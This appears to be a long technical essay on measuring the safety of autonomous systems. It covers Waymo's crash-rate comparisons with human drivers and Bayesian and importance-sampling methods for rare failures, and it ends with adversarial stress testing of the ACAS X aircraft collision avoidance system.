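Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it counted killed anybody. The upper confidence bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of them did, and 2.86 if all three did. Even the lower figure is slightly above RAND's 1.09.

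The two figures also measure different things. RAND counted people killed on all American roads, including motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets. A fair comparison needs a local benchmark for fatal crashes. Waymo has published one but has not yet applied it.

At least one person has died in a crash that involved a Waymo car, though Waymo's software does not necessarily cause such deaths. In August 2026 a car hit a man in Dallas and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The June figures do not cover Dallas or August, and there may have been other deaths. In a similar crash in Los Angeles in July, a car struck a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo, according to the company's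 account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the Los Angeles crash will probably raise its count from 3 to 4.

The count could also be too low. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't include human drivers whose cars weren't touched.

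### How the human benchmark is built

The 95% figure depends on the 58 expected crashes, which are an estimate. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates and estimates of how many miles people drive there. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its taxis use, and excludes freeways, where it has driven little so far.

It then counts vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but adds two vehicles to the human total, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would therefore make the taxis look nearly 80% more dangerous than they are.

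Waymo also adjusts for location, because driving is riskier in dense districts. It weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes. Its benchmark fell from 0.44 to 0.39 between the March and June editions, presumably because the taxis had spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area. Nobody has mileage data fine enough to adjust for the time of day. If taxis drive more at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

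Waymo corrects the human crash count for under-reporting only when comparing injuries of any severity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human count to include them. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the reduction for pedestrians about 89% instead of 93%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the count of serious crashes, so that comparison is, if anything, biased against the taxis.

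### The insurers' study and the critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American car insurers' research institute, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents. They judged that a reasonable person would probably have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places.

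Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes, so sampling error alone puts the reduction between 59% and 75%. The researchers' judgements add uncertainty that this interval does not cover. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, so the result there is weak evidence. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injuries, while the institute's 35% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes overall, the two estimates are nearly the same, at 81% and 82%. They are not fully independent, since both rely on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

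IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because companies do not have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does. Cruise, the operator in the 2023 San Francisco collision discussed below, had 50 reportable crashes, and Zoox had 10. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the data would not allow continuous monitoring if driverless cars spread widely.

Other critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. They argue, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that a new car with expensive sensors is bound to beat a fleet of old cars and distracted drivers, and that the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims partly address this objection. Waymo cites a study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human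 drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars built from 2018 to 2021. Emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end crashes, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smallest for that type, at 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving safer. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened are also down by 82%. The airbag figure is a good reply because airbags open whether or not the taxi is empty. The pedestrian figures don't depend on passengers either.

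Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, distrusts aggregate dashboards. According to Infobae, he said they can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo publishes an identifier for every crash it counts, so outsiders can check the totals. But an average over 271 million miles can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly, and a taxi that blocks a street for an hour does not affect the crash rate.

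### Many versions, one record

All these intervals assume that the same system drove every mile, but Waymo pools its driverless miles across successive releases of software and hardware. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers who study emergency braking pool data from several manufacturers. It adds that most of the miles are recent, and that it evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road.

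Pooling miles across releases is reasonable for judging whether the taxis have reduced injuries so far, but a regulator deciding about next month's release needs to know how safe that release is. Showing that one release has serious crashes no more often than human drivers takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so this would take three and a half weeks. Showing that the release is no worse than Waymo's pooled record takes about 271 million miles, or nearly sixteen months, and by then newer releases would probably have replaced it.

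A bad release could also go unnoticed in the total. Suppose the latest release had driven 5% of the miles and was ten times as dangerous as the average. It would add only 1.5 serious crashes on average, and would have a 22% chance of adding none.

Waymo's recent driving compares well with human driving even when considered alone. Between the March and June editions, Waymo drove another 51 million miles, and its count of serious crashes stayed at 3. That quarter gives an upper bound of about 28% of the human rate, without relying on miles driven by older software. The comparison is less certain in new places, because the June figures cover five cities, while Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the service in 15 American cities.

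### Conservative Bayesian inference

In judging a new release, a regulator would like to give some weight to the records of earlier releases and to what engineers know about the new one's design. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars for this purpose. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

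Let p be the limit the system has to meet, ε the better rate the assessor believes in, and θ the confidence in that belief. A system with rate λ gets through n miles without a death with probability e^(−λn). The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the system misses the limit but is most likely to have passed the test. The probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

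θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Take RAND's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, let ε be a tenth of it, and require a final probability of 95%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the conclusion needs more driving than the classical 275 million miles. One who starts at 90% needs about a quarter of that, and one who starts at 95% needs none, because 95% is already the required confidence.

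The 90% prior confidence has to come from the design, from similar systems or from simulation, because a zero-failure test would take 2.1 billion miles without a death to show with 90% confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support some prior confidence, but the set contained only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

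If a single death occurs, the method requires far more miles, and the assessor also has to name a floor, a rate below which the system cannot plausibly go. Without a floor, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which one death rules out. A floor is easy to defend for a taxi, since another driver can always crash into it. If the floor is a hundredth of the limit, the required distance rises from 76 million miles to about 500 million, compared with 435 million in a classical test that allows one death.

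Software updates are a more promising use. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that Waymo's earlier releases had serious crashes at no more than 13% of the human rate, and 90% sure that the new release is no worse than they were. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts do not overlap, so the assessor can be only 85% sure that the new release is also within the 13% limit. The formula then requires about 6.5 million miles without a serious crash to reach 95% probability that the new release is no worse than human drivers, less than half of the 14 million required by a classical test. This calculation is simplified because it treats a 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability. The engineers also still have to justify the 90% with their own tests of the update.

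### Evidence that came after deployment

Waymo had almost none of this record when it decided to deploy. According to IIHS, it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, compared its crashes with human benchmarks over 7.14 million miles, using data through October 2023. By the current benchmark, human drivers would have had only about 1.5 serious crashes over that distance, so even a record of no serious crashes could not have shown an improvement over human drivers three years after the launch.

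Kalra and Paddock had warned that it might be impossible to establish the cars' safety before release, even with other methods. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

Expanding city by city limits the harm done while the operator collects that evidence, but does not eliminate it. Over the 14 million miles needed to rule out the human rate of serious crashes, a fleet with exactly that rate would cause three such crashes on average. If the cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the third crash would have come after about 1.4 million miles on average, when the fleet was still small enough to withdraw. Cities could tolerate this harm more easily because the trips replaced human driving, which also injures people.

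As the fleet grows, it will have more crashes even if its rate per mile stays low. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell. At the pooled rate, Waymo should expect a serious crash about every 23 weeks if it drives 4 million miles a week. A fleet ten times as large would have one every two or three weeks.

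## Importance sampling on a learned highway driver

Waymo needed years on public roads to collect enough miles for its comparison of serious crashes. A simulator can produce evidence before anyone on the road is put at risk, and importance sampling is meant to reduce the number of rollouts needed by concentrating on dangerous situations. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used it to test neural networks that drive on a simulated highway, and reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling. On easier problems the speed-up can reach several thousand times. But the method can return a rate many times too low, with a small error bar and no sign that anything is wrong.

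### The driver, the traffic and the measure of danger

The researchers mainly tested a network that steered using camera images and set the car's speed using lidar, a laser range sensor. They first tuned their method on a simpler, lidar-only network because it ran about 15 times faster in simulation. They treated both networks as black boxes, looking only at how the car behaved.

Each rollout placed the test car among five others on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in Emeryville, California, which the researchers had reconstructed from survey records and satellite pictures. They varied each car's starting position, direction and speed, as well as how the other five cars drove. They simply chose the distributions for the starting conditions, such as a range of 10 to 20 metres per second for speed.

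O'Kelly and colleagues modelled the other drivers on recordings of real traffic on that road, published by the US Department of Transportation. They trained several networks to imitate the recorded driving through generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network drives, a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recordings, and the first is rewarded when the second classifies its driving as recorded. The researchers then fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer of the imitating network. Each draw from this distribution gives the surrounding cars a driving style, and the fitted density determines how common that style is. This distribution and the starting conditions made up their operating distribution. They acknowledge that the estimated rate is meaningful only if the operating distribution is accurate, and that recordings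 of people driving among people don't show how they would react to an autonomous car.

Each rollout's score is its minimum time to collision. At each moment, the simulator divides the distance to another vehicle by the speed at which the gap is closing, and the score is the lowest value in the rollout. A rollout counts as dangerous if its score falls below a threshold, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 seconds in the reported results.

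A low score isn't quite the same as a crash. The simulator measures from the centre of the test car, so the score is still above zero when the bodywork touches. In the example videos, one rollout with a score of 0.23 seconds ended in a crash and another with the same score did not, while some crashes scored as high as 0.56 seconds. Sideswipes give lower scores than front or rear collisions, so they make up a large share of the events below a low threshold. The result that the paper calls the probability of an accident is the probability of a very low score, and it doesn't measure injuries.

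### The weighted estimator

Let π(x) be the density of situation x in the operating distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

p = ∫ f(x) π(x) dx.

The tester now draws situations from a different density q(x), the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

p = ∫ f(x) w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = π(x)/q(x).

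This is the average of f(x)w(x) over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it from n rollouts:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

The ratio w is the likelihood weight. If the proposal q makes a situation a thousand times too common, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every situation in which the system can fail.

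Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) [∫ f(x) w(x) π(x) dx − p²].

When q = π, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the variance of plain sampling, p(1 − p)/n. Small weights on the failures reduce the integral and therefore the variance. The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their probability under π. Every weight then equals p and the variance is zero, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p. But a single failure region with a huge weight can make the variance far larger than that of plain sampling.

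Suppose a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution describes each situation, and the system fails when that number exceeds 4. The failure rate is 3.17 in 100,000, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it to within 10%.

Now take the draws from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half of them are failures. The weight is

w(x) = e^(8 − 4x),

which is about 1 in 3,000 at x = 4 and falls quickly beyond it. The integral in the variance formula works out as e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by p², which is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.5 per draw. For an error of 10%, the tester needs 4.5/0.01, or about 450 draws, a saving of a factor of 7,000.

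The estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution. If the true standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure rate would be about 14 in 100,000, more than four times as high, and taking more draws from the wrong distribution would not reveal the error. On the simulated highway, the reckless drivers come from the tails of a normal distribution, which the researchers fitted to fewer imitators than the distribution has dimensions.

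### The cross-entropy method

In the example, anybody can see that the proposal should sit at 4. Nobody knows in advance which mix of positions, speeds and driving styles will trouble a neural network, so O'Kelly and colleagues searched for a proposal with the cross-entropy method. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current proposal, starting with the operating distribution, and run them.
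2. Rank the rollouts by danger and keep the worst 1%, or all the real failures if they make up more than that.
3. Weight these rollouts by w, so that they reflect how common each situation is in the operating distribution.
4. Shift the proposal towards their weighted average.

In the normal example, the worst 1% of the first batch lie above 2.33 and average 2.67, so the proposal's mean moves to 2.67. About 9% of draws from there exceed 4, so the next round can use real failures. It moves the mean to 4.23, which works as well as 4. After the last round, the tester draws a fresh sample from the chosen proposal and computes the weighted estimate.

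The highway version had about 500 dimensions, and products of many likelihood ratios easily become unstable. The researchers therefore restricted the proposal distribution. They let the mean of each of the 404 network weights move by at most 0.01, left the weights' spread unchanged, and allowed only a limited range of single-peaked distributions for the starting conditions.

The learned proposal produced a recognisable kind of danger. The other cars boxed in the test car, those behind it drove 20% faster, and the imitators changed lanes and braked hard more often.

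The results below are estimated rates per 100,000 rollouts, with standard errors. The lidar figures come from 1.3 million plain rollouts and 100,000 weighted ones, and the camera figures from 50,000 of each.

| Network | Threshold (seconds) | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 |
| Lidar | 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Lidar | 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 |
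| Lidar | 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| Camera | 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| Camera | 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| Camera | 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

The "2 to 20 times" in the headline is the ratio of dangerous events found per rollout. The number of rollouts needed for a given precision depends on the variance, which fell by a factor of 2 to 16 for the lidar network, with the largest reductions for the rarest events. At 0.20 seconds there was hardly any gain, as 100,000 plain rollouts gave a standard error of 13.6, about the same as the weighted ones.

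These factors also leave out the rollouts used in the search. For the lidar network, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, or 500,000 in all, before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. Using all 600,000 for plain sampling would have cut the variance sixfold compared with 100,000 plain rollouts, so the search was worthwhile only where it cut the variance by more than that. Simulating the camera network was so much slower that the researchers limited its search to 20,000 rollouts and kept only the 1% cut-off they had tuned on the lidar network. For the camera network, importance sampling needed fewer rollouts than plain sampling to reach the same variance at most thresholds, even counting the search.

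Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are lower than the plain ones. At the thresholds of 0.19 seconds for lidar and 0.24 seconds for the camera, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The eight comparisons are not independent, because the thresholds for each network share the same rollouts, so chance may account for some of the pattern. But a proposal that missed some of the dangerous situations would also tend to produce lower estimates.

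### Failures that the sampler never visits

Suppose the system in the normal example also fails below −3.5. This region is more likely than the one above 4, with a probability of 23.3 in 100,000, so the true failure rate is 26.4 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about this second region draws the same 450 values from the normal distribution centred on 4.

The chance that a single draw falls below −3.5 is about 3 in 10¹⁴, so the sample will almost certainly look the same as before. The tester will then report a rate near 3.2 in 100,000, which is about eight times too low, with a standard error of about 10%.

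The estimator is still unbiased, but only because about one draw in 30 trillion lands in the missing region, with a weight of several billion. If that happened in a sample of 450, the estimated probability of failure would be about eight million. The true variance is so large that 10% precision would take around 9 × 10¹⁵ draws. Plain sampling would need only 378,000, about 88 of which would be failures from the lower region. The tester can't see this problem, because the sample variance reflects only the weights that were drawn.

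Under-coverage occurs when the proposal distribution almost never draws some of the situations in which the system fails, so the estimate comes out too low. Drawing more failures doesn't protect against this, because a search that concentrates on one kind of failure can draw the others less often than plain sampling would.

The highway experiment could have undersampled some kinds of failure. The researchers allowed only proposal distributions with a single peak in each starting condition, and the one they learned had 50% less variance in those conditions than the operating distribution. This proposal is efficient if the car crashes mainly when other vehicles box it in. But if the neural network that steers from camera images also steered badly in some ordinary, well-spaced traffic, the proposal would probably draw such traffic less often than plain sampling would.

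In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of the two-region example, in which the estimate settles on the wrong value while the apparent error stays small. In their tests on a two-dimensional problem with two separate peaks of failure, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. It did well with two normal distributions, but the user has to know that two are enough. In another problem, the system failed anywhere outside a five-dimensional ball, so the most likely failures lay in every direction. The estimates there remained too low even with a mixture of 75 normal distributions.

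Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, they trained proposals for rare outputs. With too little restraint, a proposal collapsed onto a few easy ways of producing the event and gave severe underestimates. When they tried to measure this under-coverage directly in a toy problem, most samples missed the neglected region, so the measured mismatch was far too small.

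### Splitting and bridge sampling

Splitting, also called subset simulation, avoids a single leap into the rare region. It sets a series of increasingly dangerous levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from one to the next. If g is a danger score and the levels rise from γ₁ to γ_K, where the system fails, then

P(g > γ_K) = P(g > γ₁) × P(g > γ₂ | g > γ₁) × … × P(g > γ_K | g > γ_(K−1)).

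The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4 can be estimated in stages, using levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. A tenth of all draws exceed the first level, and a tenth of the draws above each level exceed the next. Of those above 3.72, 31.7% also exceed 4, so the probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.17 in 100,000. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. If all the draws were independent, about 3,800 at each of the five stages, or 19,000 in total, would estimate the product with a relative error of 10%. A well-placed proposal needs only 450 draws, but the staged method doesn't require the tester to know where to place one.

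In practice the draws aren't independent. The program copies the cases that passed a level, changes each copy slightly, and keeps the change only if the case stays above the level. The copies resemble their parents, so the program may need many more of them, and cases concentrated in one region may never reach another. In the two-dimensional problem of Arief and colleagues, splitting gave an estimate 30–40% too low.

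Splitting also needs a score that rises before the failure. Suppose the score in the two-region example is x, except that anything below −3.5 counts as a failure. The first level then discards all the negative values above −3.5, from which the program could have found the second region. With 1,000 draws in the first stage, there is a 79% chance that none lands below −3.5, in which case the final estimate again leaves that region out. A score based on time to collision usually rises before a crash, because cars have to get close before they touch. A score based on an image classifier's confidence may not rise before an error, since a network can be confidently wrong.

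Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with gradual ones. Instead of discarding every case on the wrong side of a cut-off, each stage multiplies its density by a penalty that grows with its distance from failure:

ρₖ(x) = ρ₀(x) exp(−βₖ max(0, s(x) − γ)).

Here ρ₀ is the operating density, s(x) is a safety score, and the system fails when s(x) is at most γ. With β = 0 the penalty has no effect, and as β grows the distribution concentrates on the failures. The program sets each new β using the results so far.

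Because the penalty is smooth, the program can use the gradient of the safety score to move cases towards failure, while the operating density pulls them back towards likely situations. The result is again a product, here of the ratios between the total masses of neighbouring distributions and a final factor for the share of cases that fail. The program estimates each ratio through a "bridge" distribution that lies between the two neighbours. The error in this estimate grows as the neighbours overlap less, so a neural network called a normalising flow first maps both onto nearly the same bell shape. This increases the overlap without the extra rollouts that more stages would require.

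Sinha and colleagues report that the method outperformed competing techniques in tests on rocket design, on a formally verified system facing changed conditions, and on two learned systems for autonomous navigation. The method needs gradients of the safety score, either from the simulator or from an approximate model of it. These gradients can't guide the search to a failure if the score doesn't change in nearby scenarios, so better sampling alone does not rule out under-coverage. Sinha and colleagues also treat the operating distribution as known, so the estimate excludes any conditions missing from it.

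### Upper bounds with a guarantee

Because an unbiased estimate can be too low almost every time, Arief and colleagues aim for an upper bound. They assume that danger is monotone, meaning that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation at least as extreme in every respect. Under this assumption, a single safe rollout shows that the system is also safe in all situations that are milder in every respect. The method counts all other situations as failures, even though some may be safe, and estimates their total probability.

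The two-region example satisfies this assumption if it is applied separately on each side of zero. Suppose the most extreme safe rollouts so far are at 3.7 and −3.2. The method would count everything beyond them as failure and get a conservative estimate of about 79 in 100,000, three times the true rate.

The enlarged region has an irregular boundary when there are many dimensions, and efficient sampling requires a sampling distribution with a peak at the most likely point of each part of the region. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary that still encloses the whole region. An optimisation program then finds the most likely points. In a test where one car followed another, the smoother boundary reduced the number of these points from 5,644 to 42.

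The guarantee holds only if the real failures are monotone. This was plausible in the car-following test, where a set of equations controlled the follower, which crashed when the leader braked too hard. The check was to plot crashes against pairs taken from 5 of the 15 random inputs. A learned system could easily violate this condition, for example by missing a pedestrian at 30 metres but not at 20 or 40. The method would then use a safe rollout to count as safe some situations in which the system fails, and the supposed upper bound could be too low.

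*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) later measured how far the bound exceeds reference failure rates. When one car cut in front of the test car and another followed close behind, the bound was 5.33 times the reference crash rate. For a network that classified noisy pictures of traffic signs, it was 14.26 times the reference error rate. Collecting the safe rollouts in several batches, each guided by the last, reduced these factors to 2.49 and 9.54.

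The same paper offers a closer estimate that drops the safety margin and assumes that the neural network has learned the failure region correctly. It matched the reference rates to within 2% and needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the traffic signs, but only 2.4 times fewer for the cars. The agreement on traffic signs is weak evidence because the reference came from about a million plain samples, which would contain only about two errors at the estimated rate of 2 in a million. The researchers also stopped looking for likely failure points after finding the first 100, which took 72 hours, although they knew there were many more. A proposal built this way could have the gaps that the upper bound was meant to guard against.

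Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the failure region. They draw a share α of the situations from a proposal aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), so no region can hide behind a weight of billions. With n draws, V as the sample variance of the weighted results and a confidence of 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

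p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

This holds for any finite number of independent draws, provided the operating distribution is right and the simulator labels every failure correctly.

Their tests used much higher failure rates than those that matter here. In 100 million plain rollouts, a simulated quadrotor left its permitted range of heights in about 1.37% of flights. With a million rollouts and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the new bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the ordinary bound from plain sampling. The new bound is a clear improvement when failures are fairly common and the tester has a good idea of where they are.

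For very rare failures, the last term dominates. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/n, and W is always greater than 1. Therefore, however good the proposal is, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes at least 8.6 million rollouts, compared with 3 million for a plain zero-failure test.

In the two-region example, suppose half the draws come from the normal distribution centred on 4 and half from the operating distribution. With 450 draws, the bound is typically about 4%, which is valid but too loose to be useful. With a million, it is typically about 34 in 100,000, against a true rate of 26.4 in 100,000. Plain sampling with a million draws would give a slightly tighter bound, about 29 in 100,000, because the normal distribution is aimed at the smaller of the two regions. The mixture reaches the larger region only through its draws from the operating distribution, and it has half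 as many of those as a plain test of the same size.

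## Adversarial search: aircraft collision avoidance and reinforcement-learning agents

The sampler in the last example did badly because the tester had aimed it at the smaller of two failure regions. Adversarial scenario search looks for failures directly, using an optimiser or a trained opponent to steer a simulated system into them. It can find in minutes a failure that random testing would take days to reach. But finding failures doesn't measure how often they occur, and a search that finds none puts no upper limit on the failure rate unless the tester knows how much of the space of possible scenarios it covered.

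### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or other drivers' actions, and π(x) its density in the operating distribution.

1. Falsification: find any x that makes the system fail.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that make the system fail, find the one with the highest π(x).
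3. Failure probability estimation: find the total probability of all the x that make the system fail, which is the failure rate.

In the two-region example, the system fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 4 or falls below −3.5. Any failing value completes the first task, even 9, which would almost never occur. The answer to the second task is the most likely failing value, −3.5, where the density is 6.5 times as high as at 4. The answer to the third is the total probability of failure, 26.4 in 100,000, and the other two answers are not enough to calculate it. A search that started on the positive side and improved its answer in small steps would stop at 4 and miss the more likely failure at −3.5.

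Even when a search correctly finds the most likely failure, that failure may account for very little of the overall failure rate. Suppose a drone has one failure scenario with a probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The total failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, and the most likely scenario contributes about a thousandth of it.

### Steering aircraft towards each other

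Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system that monitors nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The established system is TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested ACAS X prototypes during development.

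The designers of ACAS X modelled how aircraft move, assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts, and used optimisation to compute the best advisory for each situation. Because ACAS X is not a neural network, the study provides no evidence about how neural networks fail. But the researchers received the system as a compiled program and could only observe its behaviour, as testers usually must with a large network.

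A failure here is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers turned the simulator into a decision process with one step per second. At each step a search program, the adversary, chooses how the pilots fly, and the simulator moves the aircraft accordingly. Once a pilot starts following an advisory, the adversary no longer controls that aircraft's climb or descent. A statistical model built from radar recordings of American airspace gives the probability density of each choice.

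The adversary's goal is to maximise the density of the whole sequence,

π(x₁ | s₁) × π(x₂ | s₂) × … × π(x_T | s_T),

subject to the last state being a near collision. Here sₜ is the state of the simulator at step t and xₜ is the disturbance chosen there. The reward has three parts:

- at every step before the end, log π(xₜ | sₜ);
- at the end, a fixed bonus if there was a near collision;
- otherwise, −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest.

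The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so an adversary that maximises its total reward also maximises the density of the sequence. The bonus must be large enough that an unlikely near collision always earns more total reward than a likely miss. The distance term helps guide the adversary towards near collisions, because without it a miss by 600 feet would earn the same final reward as a miss by five miles.

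The researchers optimised this reward with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each run adds to a tree of choices tried so far. At a familiar point in the tree, the program either tries something new or repeats the earlier choice x with the highest value of

Q(x) + c√(ln N / n(x)),

where Q(x) is the average reward that followed x, N is the number of visits to that point, n(x) is the number of times the program has chosen x there, and c is a constant. The second term favours choices it has rarely tried. Because the program couldn't read or save the hidden state of ACAS X, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. Replaying the same seeds always led back to the same situation.

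| Search | Starting situations | Runs from each | Situations that led to a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

For the last two rows, the program ran two simulators side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when a near collision occurred in one but not the other.

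Several of the two-aircraft failures resulted from timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot began to respond, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In other cases a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or suddenly dived or climbed towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues considered many of these cases extremely unlikely in real flying.

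The three-aircraft search found a more useful failure, in which ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and the failure occurred in rare cases when all three received conflicting messages. The development team already knew of this problem, and the teams working on both systems were addressing it.

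### Why 18% is not a failure rate

The search found a near collision from 18 of the 100 two-aircraft starting situations. This figure depends on the search effort. If every run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a near collision, 2,000 random runs from each situation would find one in about 18% of situations. An adversarial search can reach the same figure when the true chance is far lower. The starting situations were also likely to lead to trouble.

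The researchers compared their search with plain random sampling, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. The search found more near collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit.

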